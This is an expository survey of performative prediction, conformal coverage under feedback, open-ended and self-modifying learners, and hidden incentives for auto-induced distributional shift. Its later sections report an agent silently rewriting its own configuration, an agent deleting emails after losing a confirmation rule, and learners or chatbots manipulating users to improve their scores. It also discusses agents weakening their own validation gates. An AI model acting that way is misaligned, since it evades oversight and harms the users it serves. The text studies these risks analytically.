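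Every test must be continuous in p, since otherwise the sum could jump over zero. This requirement excludes tests that would detect the error in the forecasts of 49% and 51%. On any test whose weight changes by no more than the forecast does, these forecasts score within about 0.005 of zero. A test that counts only forecasts below 50% gives 0.255, because every pupil with a forecast of 49% fails. A calibration chart with separate bars for 40–50% and 50–60% would therefore show failure rates of 100% and 0%, while one with a single bar for 45–55% would look perfect.

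The number of cases required is manageable, but larger than a reader might expect from the word "efficient". With ten tests and 100,000 cases, Perdomo's bound guarantees at 95% confidence that every test comes within about 0.04 of zero. For a district with a tenth of the pupils, this guarantee still allows an average error of about 39 percentage points. Actual errors will usually be much smaller, since the bound allows for the worst possible reactions.

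The theorem also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not features, and that each case's outcome depends only on its own features and forecast. These assumptions fit a school with enough tutors for everyone. If tutors are scarce, one pupil's forecast affects another pupil's chances, and the theorem does not apply. It does not cover applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better credit score either.

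Kakade and Foster (2008), in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, studied a case where people's actions do depend on each other. The players of a repeated game see a public forecast of play and choose their best responses to it. The forecasts come from a deterministic algorithm that is calibrated in a weak sense. Over time, the frequencies of play approach combinations of Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If Holmes and Moriarty played repeatedly, with equal stakes at both stations, the only equilibrium would be for each to choose a station at random. A public forecast of 50% for each station could then remain accurate in the long run, although any forecast of where a single journey ends would still fail.

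### Calibrated but uninformative

Passing the tests does not show that a forecast is useful. Suppose investors trust an analyst so much that a company's chance of success equals the probability the analyst announces. If the analyst always announces 1/2, half the companies succeed and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared error is 1/4. Announcing 0 or 1 every time would reduce the error to zero.

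In this example every constant forecast is calibrated, so the analyst could choose a better one. Perdomo constructs a case where this is impossible. The probability of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Only forecasts that stay close to 1/2 can pass every continuous test with an arbitrarily small error, and their squared error of about 1/4 is essentially the worst possible. Always forecasting 0 has a squared error of only 0.01, but requiring exact calibration rules it out because the event still happens 1% of the time.

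Perdomo also proves that, for binary outcomes, a forecaster who passes a suitable list of tests is performatively stable under squared error. Calibrated forecasts therefore have the same weakness as stable models.

Feedback also limits what an evaluator can learn from a track record. When a forecaster passes all the tests, the outcomes look as if they were drawn from the stated probabilities and unaffected by the forecasts. An analyst whose forecasts affect companies would then have the same kind of record as someone forecasting coin flips. To detect the influence, the evaluator would have to withhold some forecasts or vary them at random.

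### Split conformal prediction

For quantities such as the length of a hospital stay, a range is often more useful than a probability. Split conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into ranges or sets with a chosen coverage of 1 − α:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and leave it unchanged afterwards.
2. For each of m other cases, compute a score that is larger when the model fits the outcome worse, such as the absolute error.
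3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, include every outcome whose score would be at most q.

With 99 held-out patients and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that is 2.5 days and the model predicts a stay of six days, the range is 3.5 to 8.5 days.

The guarantee holds because a new case that is exchangeable with the 99 held-out ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking of scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and ties can only raise the coverage. A poor model will produce wide ranges, but they will still cover 90% of outcomes.

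This 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new patients. If there are no ties, the coverage a particular hospital gets has a standard deviation of about three percentage points with 99 held-out patients and about one point with 999.

Deploying the model can break exchangeability between the held-out cases and the new ones. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the calibration data come from an older model's deployment, coverage under the new model is at least 1 − α minus the distance between the data distributions under the two models. A distance of 0.05 reduces a 90% guarantee to 85%.

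If the calibration data come from the new model's deployment, this distance is zero and the full 90% coverage holds, however strong the feedback is. A hospital can deploy a model that drastically changes patient care, collect fresh outcomes, and compute valid ranges from them, as long as the model and the way people respond to it stay the same.

The proof assumes that people react to the model and not to the ranges. If doctors behave differently once they see "3.5 to 8.5 days", the calibration data, which were collected before the ranges were published, no longer reflect current conditions. *Who Moved My Distribution?* describes this problem for a controller whose new safety margin changes how other agents move.

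### Forecasting coverage at equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro mainly study the harder problem of getting prediction sets to have the promised coverage on data produced by the stable model, which repeated retraining may eventually reach. Their sensitivity L is the largest ratio of the total variation distance between two models' data distributions to the distance between the models.

One of their examples is a bank that lends to everyone with a credit score above a cutoff between 0 and 1. Getting a loan changes an applicant's probability of repaying by λ, and the density of applicants at any score is at most B. Moving the cutoff affects only applicants with scores between the old and new cutoffs, so L is at most λB. If λ = 0.2 and B = 2, moving the cutoff by 0.05 shifts the data by at most 0.02.

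Their transfer theorem applies to a model at a distance d from the stable model. If the bank calibrates the sets on fresh data from its current model, their coverage on the stable model's data is at least

1 − α − Ld

The proof takes two steps. First, fresh calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α on the current model's data. Second, changing to the stable model's data reduces the probability of any event, including the event that the set contains the outcome, by at most Ld.

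The bank can't observe d directly, but if retraining shrinks distances by a factor ρ < 1 each round, d is at most the size of the next retraining step divided by 1 − ρ. When ρ is close to 1, d can still be large even if the step is small. With L and ρ both 0.9, a step of 0.01 means d could be as large as 0.1, which would lower the guaranteed coverage at equilibrium from 90% to 81%.

### When L reaches 1

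Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the only limit on L is 1 or higher, no procedure with a fixed number of samples can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and informative sets, meaning sets that exclude at least one outcome at least some of the time.

Their proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart, both with L = 1. A model forecasts an event with probability θ, and retraining sets θ to the observed frequency. In the first environment, the event happens slightly more often than forecast, with probability θ + η, capped at 1 − η. In the second, it happens slightly less often, with probability θ − η, but never below η.

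Suppose η is 0.005. If the model forecasts 50%, the event happens 50.5% of the time in the first environment and 49.5% in the second. Telling the two environments apart with a 5% error rate in each direction would take about 27,000 cases. But each retraining moves the forecast another half a percentage point, up in the first environment and down in the second, and the stable forecasts are 99.5% and 0.5% respectively. At equilibrium, a 90% prediction set with only one outcome must contain "it happens" in the first environment and "it doesn't happen" in the second.

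Some choices of θ make the environments easier to distinguish, but for any sample size n, no choice distinguishes them reliably when η is a small enough fraction of 1/n. A procedure must then either risk predicting the wrong outcome or include both outcomes in its forecast. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because a smaller η makes the environments just as hard to distinguish with the larger sample.

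The theorem covers all environments whose sensitivity is at most L, and the two hard ones belong to that class for every L of 1 or more, so it does not show that every system with L above 1 is unpredictable. L measures only the size of the reaction, not its direction, and other environments in the class can be easy to predict, especially when people react against the forecast. If the frequency falls continuously as the announced probability rises, the two are equal at exactly one point. A forecaster can find that point by trying a value, seeing whether the frequency is higher or lower than it, and moving in that direction. This works even if the reaction is steeper than one for one, where ordinary retraining could overshoot further each round.

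L also depends on units. A bank that records its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 divides L by 100 without changing anything about its applicants. The threshold of 1 has a clear meaning in the proof because the model there is a probability and retraining sets it to the observed frequency. L is then the largest fraction of a change in the forecast that can appear as a change in the observed frequency in the next round of data. For other models, comparing L with 1 is informative only if the units are similarly natural.

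### The cost below the threshold

When L is below 1, coverage at equilibrium is possible, but feedback magnifies statistical error. Suppose a forecast of θ makes the event's probability a + Lθ, so the stable forecast is a/(1 − L). An error of δ in estimating a then produces an error of δ/(1 − L) in the stable forecast. At L = 0.9, an error of half a percentage point in a shifts the stable forecast by five percentage points.

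Since statistical error falls with the square root of the sample size, the number of samples needed for a given precision grows as 1/(1 − L)². Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the "price of performativity". It is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at L = 0.7, and 100 at L = 0.9. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no procedure that gives informative sets can avoid this growth in the worst case.

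They also give a procedure that matches this rate, again up to logarithmic factors, when the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the ratio of the two constants is moderate, and the contraction factor is below 1. The institution retrains for several rounds and discards the early models, which still depend on the starting point. It averages the parameters of the later models to reduce noise, deploys the average, and calibrates on fresh data. Without smoothness and strong convexity, their other procedure needs a number of samples that grows like 1/(1 − L)³, which is a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

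In simulations, Mahrous and Di Pietro drew outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ and measured how many samples it took to bring the shortfall from 90% coverage below two percentage points. For L between 0 and 0.7, the number was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97, or about 200 samples without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. The roughly sixfold increase at L = 0.7 is smaller than the elevenfold increase predicted by theory because part of the sample requirement doesn't depend on feedback. In a separate simulation at L = 0.9, the procedure had not converged with 1,000 samples or fewer, but it followed the predicted rate from 5,000 samples.

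A third simulation placed the model at various distances from equilibrium. Coverage always stayed above the transfer theorem's bound in the range where the theory should be most accurate, and must often have been far above it. For L = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the bound guarantees only 65% coverage, but the calculated coverage in this normal model is about 87%.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran the two environments with L = 1. The procedure failed, either by missing the coverage target or by including both outcomes, in every run with 100 samples and every run with 5,000 or more. The failure rate fell to about 74% at 500 samples. With 5,000 or more, over 99.7% of runs gave sets with both outcomes, so almost all of those failures were uninformative rather than misleading. In a related test with L from 0.7 to 1.2, the sets became less informative as L approached 1 from below, even with 300,000 samples.

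A more realistic test used a public credit dataset and simulated applicants who manipulated their features to varying degrees. Ranges calibrated on the unmanipulated data fell well below 90% coverage as manipulation increased. The retraining procedure stayed close to 90%, with noticeably wider ranges. This shows that calibrating on old data can give poor coverage, but it was a weak baseline. The retraining procedure also had fresh calibration data, which would have given the original model 90% coverage without retraining. The test therefore doesn't show how much the search for equilibrium contributed.

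### Certifying the present system or forecasting its settled state

Perdomo's forecasts are calibrated however strongly outcomes react to them, but Mahrous and Di Pietro find that no procedure can guarantee informative coverage at equilibrium once L may reach 1. They explain that the two results concern different properties, since calibration requires probabilities to be right on average, while an informative prediction set has to exclude an outcome. For example, a forecast of 50% for every case can be calibrated without ruling out either outcome.

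This is correct, but a difference in timing matters at least as much. Suppose that in the two environments with η = 0.005, the institution deploys a model that announces 2% and keeps it. The event then happens 2.5% of the time in one environment and 1.5% in the other. The forecast is calibrated to within half a percentage point in both, and the prediction "it won't happen" is right at least 97.5% of the time. A sample from the deployed model can confirm this even though L = 1.

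If the institution retrains instead, the model goes from 2% to 99.5% in the first environment over 195 rounds, which is nearly four years if it retrains weekly. In the second environment, the model ends at 0.5%. The current system is easy to certify in both environments, but where it eventually settles depends on a drift that may be too small to detect.

The same example shows how Perdomo can find approximately stable forecasts when the stable model can't be found. On the data that the 2% model produces, the best alternative lowers the expected squared error by only 0.000025, so the model is almost stable in terms of loss. But in the first environment it is 97.5 points away from the exactly stable model. The transfer theorem requires closeness to the stable model, which a small gain from retraining doesn't establish.

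A hospital that keeps one model for a year only needs forecasts that are valid for that model. It can deploy the model, wait for the response to settle, and calibrate on outcomes observed after that. A regulator who approves a system that will retrain every week for years needs forecasts that stay valid as the system retrains, which requires a limit on how much the system and its data can change.

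Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments, and weakening the model's influence on decisions if L is 1 or more. Institutions rarely know L, however, and pilots cannot rule out a high value, for the same reason that past deployments cannot show that retraining will converge. Small errors in the estimate also matter when L is close to 1. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true value is 0.9, the theoretical sample requirement is 100 times the baseline instead of 25 times. But these are worst-case figures, and a particular system may need far fewer samples.

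Certifying the present system does not require knowing L, but outcomes must arrive before the model changes. If a bank retrains its model every quarter and needs a year to learn whether a loan will default, its newest calibration data always come from a model about four versions old. The bank needs either a bound on how far four updates can shift the data or a method with a different kind of guarantee, such as adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its prediction ranges as errors come in.

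## Theory of open-ended and self-modifying learners: what no fixed forecaster can predict

A guarantee of coverage at equilibrium is useful only if the system approaches an equilibrium. Some learners may never reach one, such as a game-playing agent that trains against ever stronger copies of itself, or a coding agent that keeps rewriting its own tools. If there is no final state to forecast, we need to know how long today's forecast will stay accurate and whether updating it helps.

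### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be designs, proofs or successive versions of an agent. At time t the observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, X_T, with loss ℓ(t, T). The system is novel if

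for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at time t, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better. A system with both properties is open-ended for that observer.

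A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once the observer knows the distribution of the noise, next month's picture is no harder to predict than the next second's. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels may be novel, but it isn't learnable, because the past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

For a case that meets both conditions, suppose a chess program retrains every week on its own games. Its style lies on a scale from defensive (negative) to aggressive (positive) and moves one point up or down each week with equal probability. The best forecast of its future style is its current style, and the expected squared error equals the number of weeks ahead. The program also crashes in 2% of its games whatever its style, because the crashes come from software that retraining does not change.

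| Forecast made in | Squared error for style in week 52 | Squared error for style in week 104 | Squared error for a crash in either week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 52 | 104 | 0.0196 |
| Week 26 | 26 | 78 | 0.0196 |
| Week 51 | 1 | 53 | 0.0196 |

The errors for style grow from left to right (novelty) and shrink from top to bottom (learnability). A forecast of style that is never updated gets worse every week, while one that is updated weekly is always off by exactly one point.

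Every open-ended system has a weaker version of this pattern. The expected error of a frozen forecast need not rise at every step, but it will eventually exceed its largest value from any test period. The error can still level off. If something pulled the program's style back towards a fixed average each week, the error would approach a ceiling without reaching it. The program would still meet the definition of open-ended, but anyone with a long enough record could forecast how often it will play in each style.

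Updating always improves the forecast of a given artifact, but forecasts of the coming week need not improve from one year to the next. If the program's weekly jumps grew over time, those forecasts would get steadily worse despite perfect updating, even though the program would still be learnable.

### Unpredictable designs, predictable failures

An observer who scores only predictions of crashes would not call the chess program open-ended, since a frozen forecast of 2% is as good in week 104 as in week 1. Hughes and colleagues intend the definition to depend on the observer in this way. The observer chooses a loss based on which features they want to learn about, and has to do so without knowledge of the system.

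A system's designs can therefore be unpredictable while its failure rate is predictable. The reverse can also happen, since a program that never changes its style could crash more often as people install it on older machines. The constant 2% came from an assumption about the software, not from the definition. Anyone who forecasts an agent's failure rate while its designs keep changing needs a similar reason to think the changes don't affect failures, such as an external check that every new design must pass.

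Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of an open-ended system. Its successive versions kept finding strategies that beat human experts, including experts who had studied earlier versions, and people who studied its play did better against it. But the results of the late versions' matches against people would have been easy to predict.

A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, produced fewer surprises after about a month of training because the tasks and the agent's network were both limited. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. The observer may also reach a limit. A reader working through ever harder encyclopedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, and after that a longer history doesn't help.

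Neither novelty nor learnability implies improvement, since the chess program's style can change forever without its play getting better. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to the definition for this reason in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They propose measuring how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep the time-average of this amount growing in proportion to time.

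An environment with finitely many actions fails the test, because an agent needs only a limited amount of information to identify the best action. One environment that passes has an endless list of switches. Each switch has a random effect that is harmful on average, but some switches help, and there are always more of these to find. The environment still passes if each reward is either a success or a failure. In that case, an agent can keep learning forever while its success rate, already close to 100%, barely changes.

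### Unpredictability as a safety problem

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the unpredictability of open-ended agents is a reason to work out their safety before deploying them. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition and point out that a safety test covers artifacts that exist now, while the system will go on to produce less predictable ones. For instance, a system that makes scientific discoveries might make one that helps someone build a biological weapon, and nobody could tell in advance which discovery it would be.

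To formalise this, they assign each artifact a harm h and define its estimated risk as

R_t(X_T) = E[h(X_T) | M_t]

where M_t is what the observer knows at time t. Safety certification fails if the risk is acceptable for one artifact, R_t(X_T) ≤ ε, but not for a later one, R_t(X_T′) > ε. Both are estimates made at time t, however, so the observer already knows that the later artifact is too risky. The formula describes a certificate with an expiry date, and a regulator could print the date on it. A harm that the observer's estimate misses altogether would be a worse problem, and the formula doesn't capture it.

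Novelty alone doesn't imply growing risk either. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability without some measure of human values. Harm doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone either, as the chess program's constant crash rate shows.

The cited incidents are only partly about novelty. In one, an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent system, began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. An agent with no tendency to produce novelty could lose an instruction in the same way. In a more relevant case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks.

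The best reply to the position paper relies on learnability. If observers can learn from a system's history, they can update their forecasts and safeguards as it develops, so safety need not depend on a one-off forecast. Hughes and colleagues argue that some safety problems may be impossible to foresee but solvable once they arise, so people and AI systems together should be able to adapt to failures and get stronger from them. They add that a system would stop being open-ended for people who could no longer understand its products.

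Sheth and colleagues also want oversight that adapts, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to settle before deployment. Adaptation works only if people notice a problem while they can still correct it. If reviewing the chess program takes four weeks, the relevant squared error is four instead of one. Learning from a failure comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Learnability is also a weak guarantee, since it requires only that more history reduce the loss by some amount, however small.

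One of their proposals, a limit on how much successive artifacts may differ, would help forecasters directly. The chess program in effect has such a limit. Its style can change by at most one point a week, so in four weeks it will be within four points of where it is today.

### Agents that change what they can learn

Self-modification also makes an agent's error rate harder to forecast, because the agent can keep revising itself until it passes a test without getting better at new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies when such an agent is still guaranteed to be able to learn. It assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the environment stays the same while the agent changes.

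"Learnable" here describes the agent's task, not what an observer can predict. The agent picks one rule from a family. The family is learnable if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples is enough, whatever the data distribution, to bring the agent's error within ε of the best rule's error in that family with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called a distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

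Whether such a sample size exists depends on the family's capacity. For yes/no rules, the usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no such rule labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no".

In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. At degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1. At degree 299, the agent can fit any labels on 300 different numbers, even coin flips, so a perfect score on those 300 is no evidence about the next one. Changing the training method while keeping the same degree does not increase the VC dimension.

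They prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification exactly when the union of all the families the agent could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each family separately is not enough, because the agent could look at its data and then switch to a family whose only rule is a lookup table of the correct answers for those data. Each such family has a VC dimension of 0, but the agent can fit any data by choosing among them.

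The proof combines two classical results. If the union has VC dimension K and the agent has m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error is within

c√((K + log(1/δ))/m)

of the true error for every rule in the union at once, where c is a constant. It therefore doesn't matter how the agent arrived at its choice.

If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m there are 2m cases that the union can label in every possible way. Suppose coin flips determine the labels and the agent is given m examples drawn at random from these cases. It sees at most half of the cases and can only guess the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%, even though some rule in the union makes no errors. This holds for every m, so no sample size can guarantee an expected error below 25%.

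### The two-gate rule

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a modification only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation:** the error on a separate validation sample falls by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is a bound on the gap between measured and true error, and τ is a chosen margin.
- **Capacity:** the new family lies inside a reference family of limited capacity, which the designers fixed before seeing the validation sample.

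The old version's true error may be lower than its measured error by up to ε_V, and the new version's may be higher by up to ε_V. The 2ε_V covers both, so each accepted modification lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation sample indefinitely because the bound holds for the whole reference family. An audit that judges successive proposals needs this kind of argument.

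The rule also means that the agent eventually has to stop modifying itself. If its error starts at 20%, the best rule in the reference family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most ten modifications. To let it improve further, the designers would have to raise the capacity limit as data accumulate, and each new limit needs its own guarantee. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues note that if the agent can edit them, something else has to protect them, and they don't claim to solve the resulting regress.

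For large networks, the bound is too loose to be of much use. The following examples assume c = 1 and 95% confidence. With a capacity of 10 and 10,000 validation cases, ε_V is 3.6 percentage points, so a modification has to lower the measured error by more than seven points. For a network with a capacity of a billion, reducing ε_V to five points takes about 400 billion cases. With only a million cases, ε_V is far above 100%, so no modification can pass the validation gate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks often do much better than such worst-case bounds suggest.

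Counting the agent's attempts can sometimes give a better bound. Suppose the agent never sees the validation cases and learns only whether each proposal passed. Over 100 proposals, it could propose at most 2¹⁰⁰ different versions, regardless of its network's size. With 10,000 cases, a standard bound for finite families then gives an ε_V of about six percentage points. If testers draw a fresh sample for each version, as in the 300-trial example, capacity doesn't affect the bound.

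*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity condition to safety training. Human feedback, written principles and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) supply a finite number of corrections. If self-modification can increase the agent's capacity without limit, these corrections may eventually stop generalising to new situations. This is a reasonable concern, but the theorem shows only that generalisation is no longer guaranteed in the worst case.

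### When the data keep moving

The capacity theorem does not apply to an agent whose actions change its own data, because the examples no longer come from one fixed distribution. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, allows the distribution to change and bounds the gap between past performance and performance one step later.

In this model, the next data distribution depends on the current one, the learner's action and outside influences. Zaichyk measures movement by the Fisher–Rao distance, which is larger when samples make it easier to tell two distributions apart. A rise in a failure rate from 1% to 3%, for instance, is a distance of 0.148, whereas a rise from 49% to 51% is only 0.040. Over T steps, the movement adds up to a "drift budget":

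C_T = Σ (d_t + ακ_t)

Here d_t is how far the distribution would have moved at step t without the learner's action, κ_t is the approximate effect of the action, and α is a constant.

The theorem compares the learner's average loss on the data it met with the average loss its models would have had one step later. The expected gap is at most of the order of

1/√T + C_T/T

plus a small correction if the actions have small effects. The term 1/√T comes from sampling noise. The term C_T/T comes from an assumption that moving the distribution by one unit changes the expected loss by at most a constant.

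The bound therefore depends on total movement only through its average per step, C_T/T. When retraining converges as quickly as it does in the coin example, the distribution moves a finite distance in total, so C_T/T shrinks to zero. If the distribution keeps moving by 0.01 per step, C_T/T stays at 0.01. With the constants set to 1, sampling noise falls to 0.01 after 10,000 steps, but more data never brings the bound below 0.01. Zaichyk proves that, up to constants, this floor is unavoidable in the worst case.

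Forecasts further ahead are harder because the movement can accumulate. At 0.01 per step, the expected loss could change by 0.52 over 52 steps. That figure assumes a limit on future movement, but C_T describes only past movement.

A small average gap can hide large individual errors, as with the school's forecasts of which pupils would fail. Zaichyk therefore also tracks the average size of the change from one step to the next.

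The drift budget can also be too pessimistic. If the data include whole chess games, every change in the program's style adds to C_T, even for a forecaster who cares only about crashes. A monitor that records only crashes would miss those changes. Zaichyk shows that partial monitoring can make the drift look smaller than it is, but never larger.

The proof assumes that the data distributions stay in a bounded region of one smooth family and that each action has a smooth effect. Users who invent an entirely new kind of job for an agent could move the data outside that family, so the bound does not cover some of the novelty that makes open-ended systems hard to forecast. Separating d_t from κ_t is also hard in practice because it requires knowing what would have happened if the learner had not acted.

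Neither theorem covers an agent that rewrites itself while also changing what its users do. Wang and colleagues suggest that a guarantee for changing data would still need a capacity limit, along with different statistical tools. If an agent can change several of its parts at once, the limit has to apply to every combination of parts it could reach. They leave open how to compute such a limit and how conservative it would have to be.

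## Simulations of learners rewarded for changing their own data

Ordinary retraining ignores a model's influence on its data, so it can end at the worst possible model. A learner that exploited this influence could cause a different problem, because it might improve its score by making people easier to predict. The abstract of a University of Cambridge talk, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019), describes an agent that predicts when someone wants coffee. It learns that the person has coffee in the morning, then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in.

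The talk discussed an early version of the 2020 paper in which Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift". They tested several training methods in small simulated environments to see which ones lead a learner to exploit opportunities to cause this kind of shift.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's measured performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a classifier could improve its test score by fitting the test set, but developers normally hide this incentive by keeping the test set out of training.

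A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals because the learner is not capable enough or has not trained for long enough. Good behaviour in a complicated environment is therefore poor evidence that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the first number was above 0.5, in which case its variance is 0. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes σ² from the next one. If σ² is 1, the learner can accept 0.25 more expected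 loss now to avoid 1 in the next round, and it fails the test if it does so.

Plain gradient descent passes because it moves each prediction in the direction that reduces the current error, which is towards 0. The easier target in the next round lowers that round's loss, but the update for that loss does not account for the earlier prediction's effect on the target.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

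| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so an agent that always defects averages −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the training objective to count only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test because it gives up current reward to improve its future situation. The baseline method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, and on its own it almost always passes.

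### What happens when training copies the best performers

Population-based training adds an outer loop of selection around an ordinary learning algorithm. It runs many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In the unit tests, selection used only each learner's performance on the last step of the interval.

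With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests, even though the inner algorithm still optimized only for the current round. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that earns more now because it gave up reward in earlier rounds, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon, because an action early in the interval can improve the score at the end. To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

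But population-based training also produced cooperation at T = 1, so a longer horizon can't fully explain it. The second mechanism is a correlation between an agent's current policy and the situation its past actions created. Suppose five agents all cooperate, earning 0, until one starts to defect. It earns 1/2, so a copy of it replaces another agent. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected last time, while its copy earns 1/2. A round later, both defectors earn −1/2. The three cooperators still earn 0, so copies of them gradually replace the defectors. Selection on a single round's reward favours agents that have been cooperating for a while.

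Krueger and colleagues found the same mechanism in Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Their version acted at random 10% of the time and gave no weight to future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs that included these five, ten failed, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

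Suppose the agent has spent half its time mostly cooperating and half mostly defecting. Within either period, defecting yields 0.5 more reward on average. But most of its defections come from the period when earlier defections were also lowering its reward. Across both periods, the average reward is about −0.41 for defecting and −0.10 for cooperating, so cooperation looks better. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison.

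The Q-learning failures also required a special start, in which the agent began in the state that follows cooperation and had an artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little indication of how often such algorithms would fail to be short-sighted in practice.

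### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, it improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place. Under population-based training that learner is a competitor, so cooperating becomes a disadvantage.

Context swapping brought failures close to the baseline level in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, context swapping also prevented Q-learning agents from cooperating most of the time.

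The next experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, with more loyal types arriving more often, and a small neural network predicts which article they will click. The predicted article appears at the top of the page. That type of user then becomes more interested in that article's topic (concept shift), and its loyalty changes according to how much it likes the article (covariate shift). The network can become more accurate by learning what users want, by strengthening their existing interests, or by losing users who are hard to predict.

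Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with populations of 20 networks, with and without the copying step of population-based training. With copying, accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might cause more shift simply because it shows people more of what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal accuracy. Copying was associated with more shift only above 60% accuracy, and with less shift at low accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong networks can exploit the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy is itself partly a result of the shift. Still, someone who tested only weak networks could wrongly forecast that population-based training reduces the problem.

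Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here, and it slowed learning when there was no copying. As users in the different copies of the site diverge, the best recommendations for one copy may be wrong for the next. A remedy that assumes similar environments can therefore work in a simple test but fail in a setting where the environments differ.

### What the toy environments can show

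The unit tests weaken any forecast that relies on a system's objective alone. The same loss and the same inner algorithm led to opposite behaviour once an outer loop chose which learners to keep. If a developer measures the failure rate of a system trained by gradient descent and then adds population-based training, that rate can't be assumed to hold for the new system.

A company that runs two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with better ratings has created an outer loop, even if it doesn't call it that. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users' prompts depend on a model's earlier responses, so each version partly determines the questions the company evaluates it on. A version could win by leading users to ask easier questions. Repeatedly keeping the winner might then select for models that do this, even if each model's own training gave no weight to future ratings.

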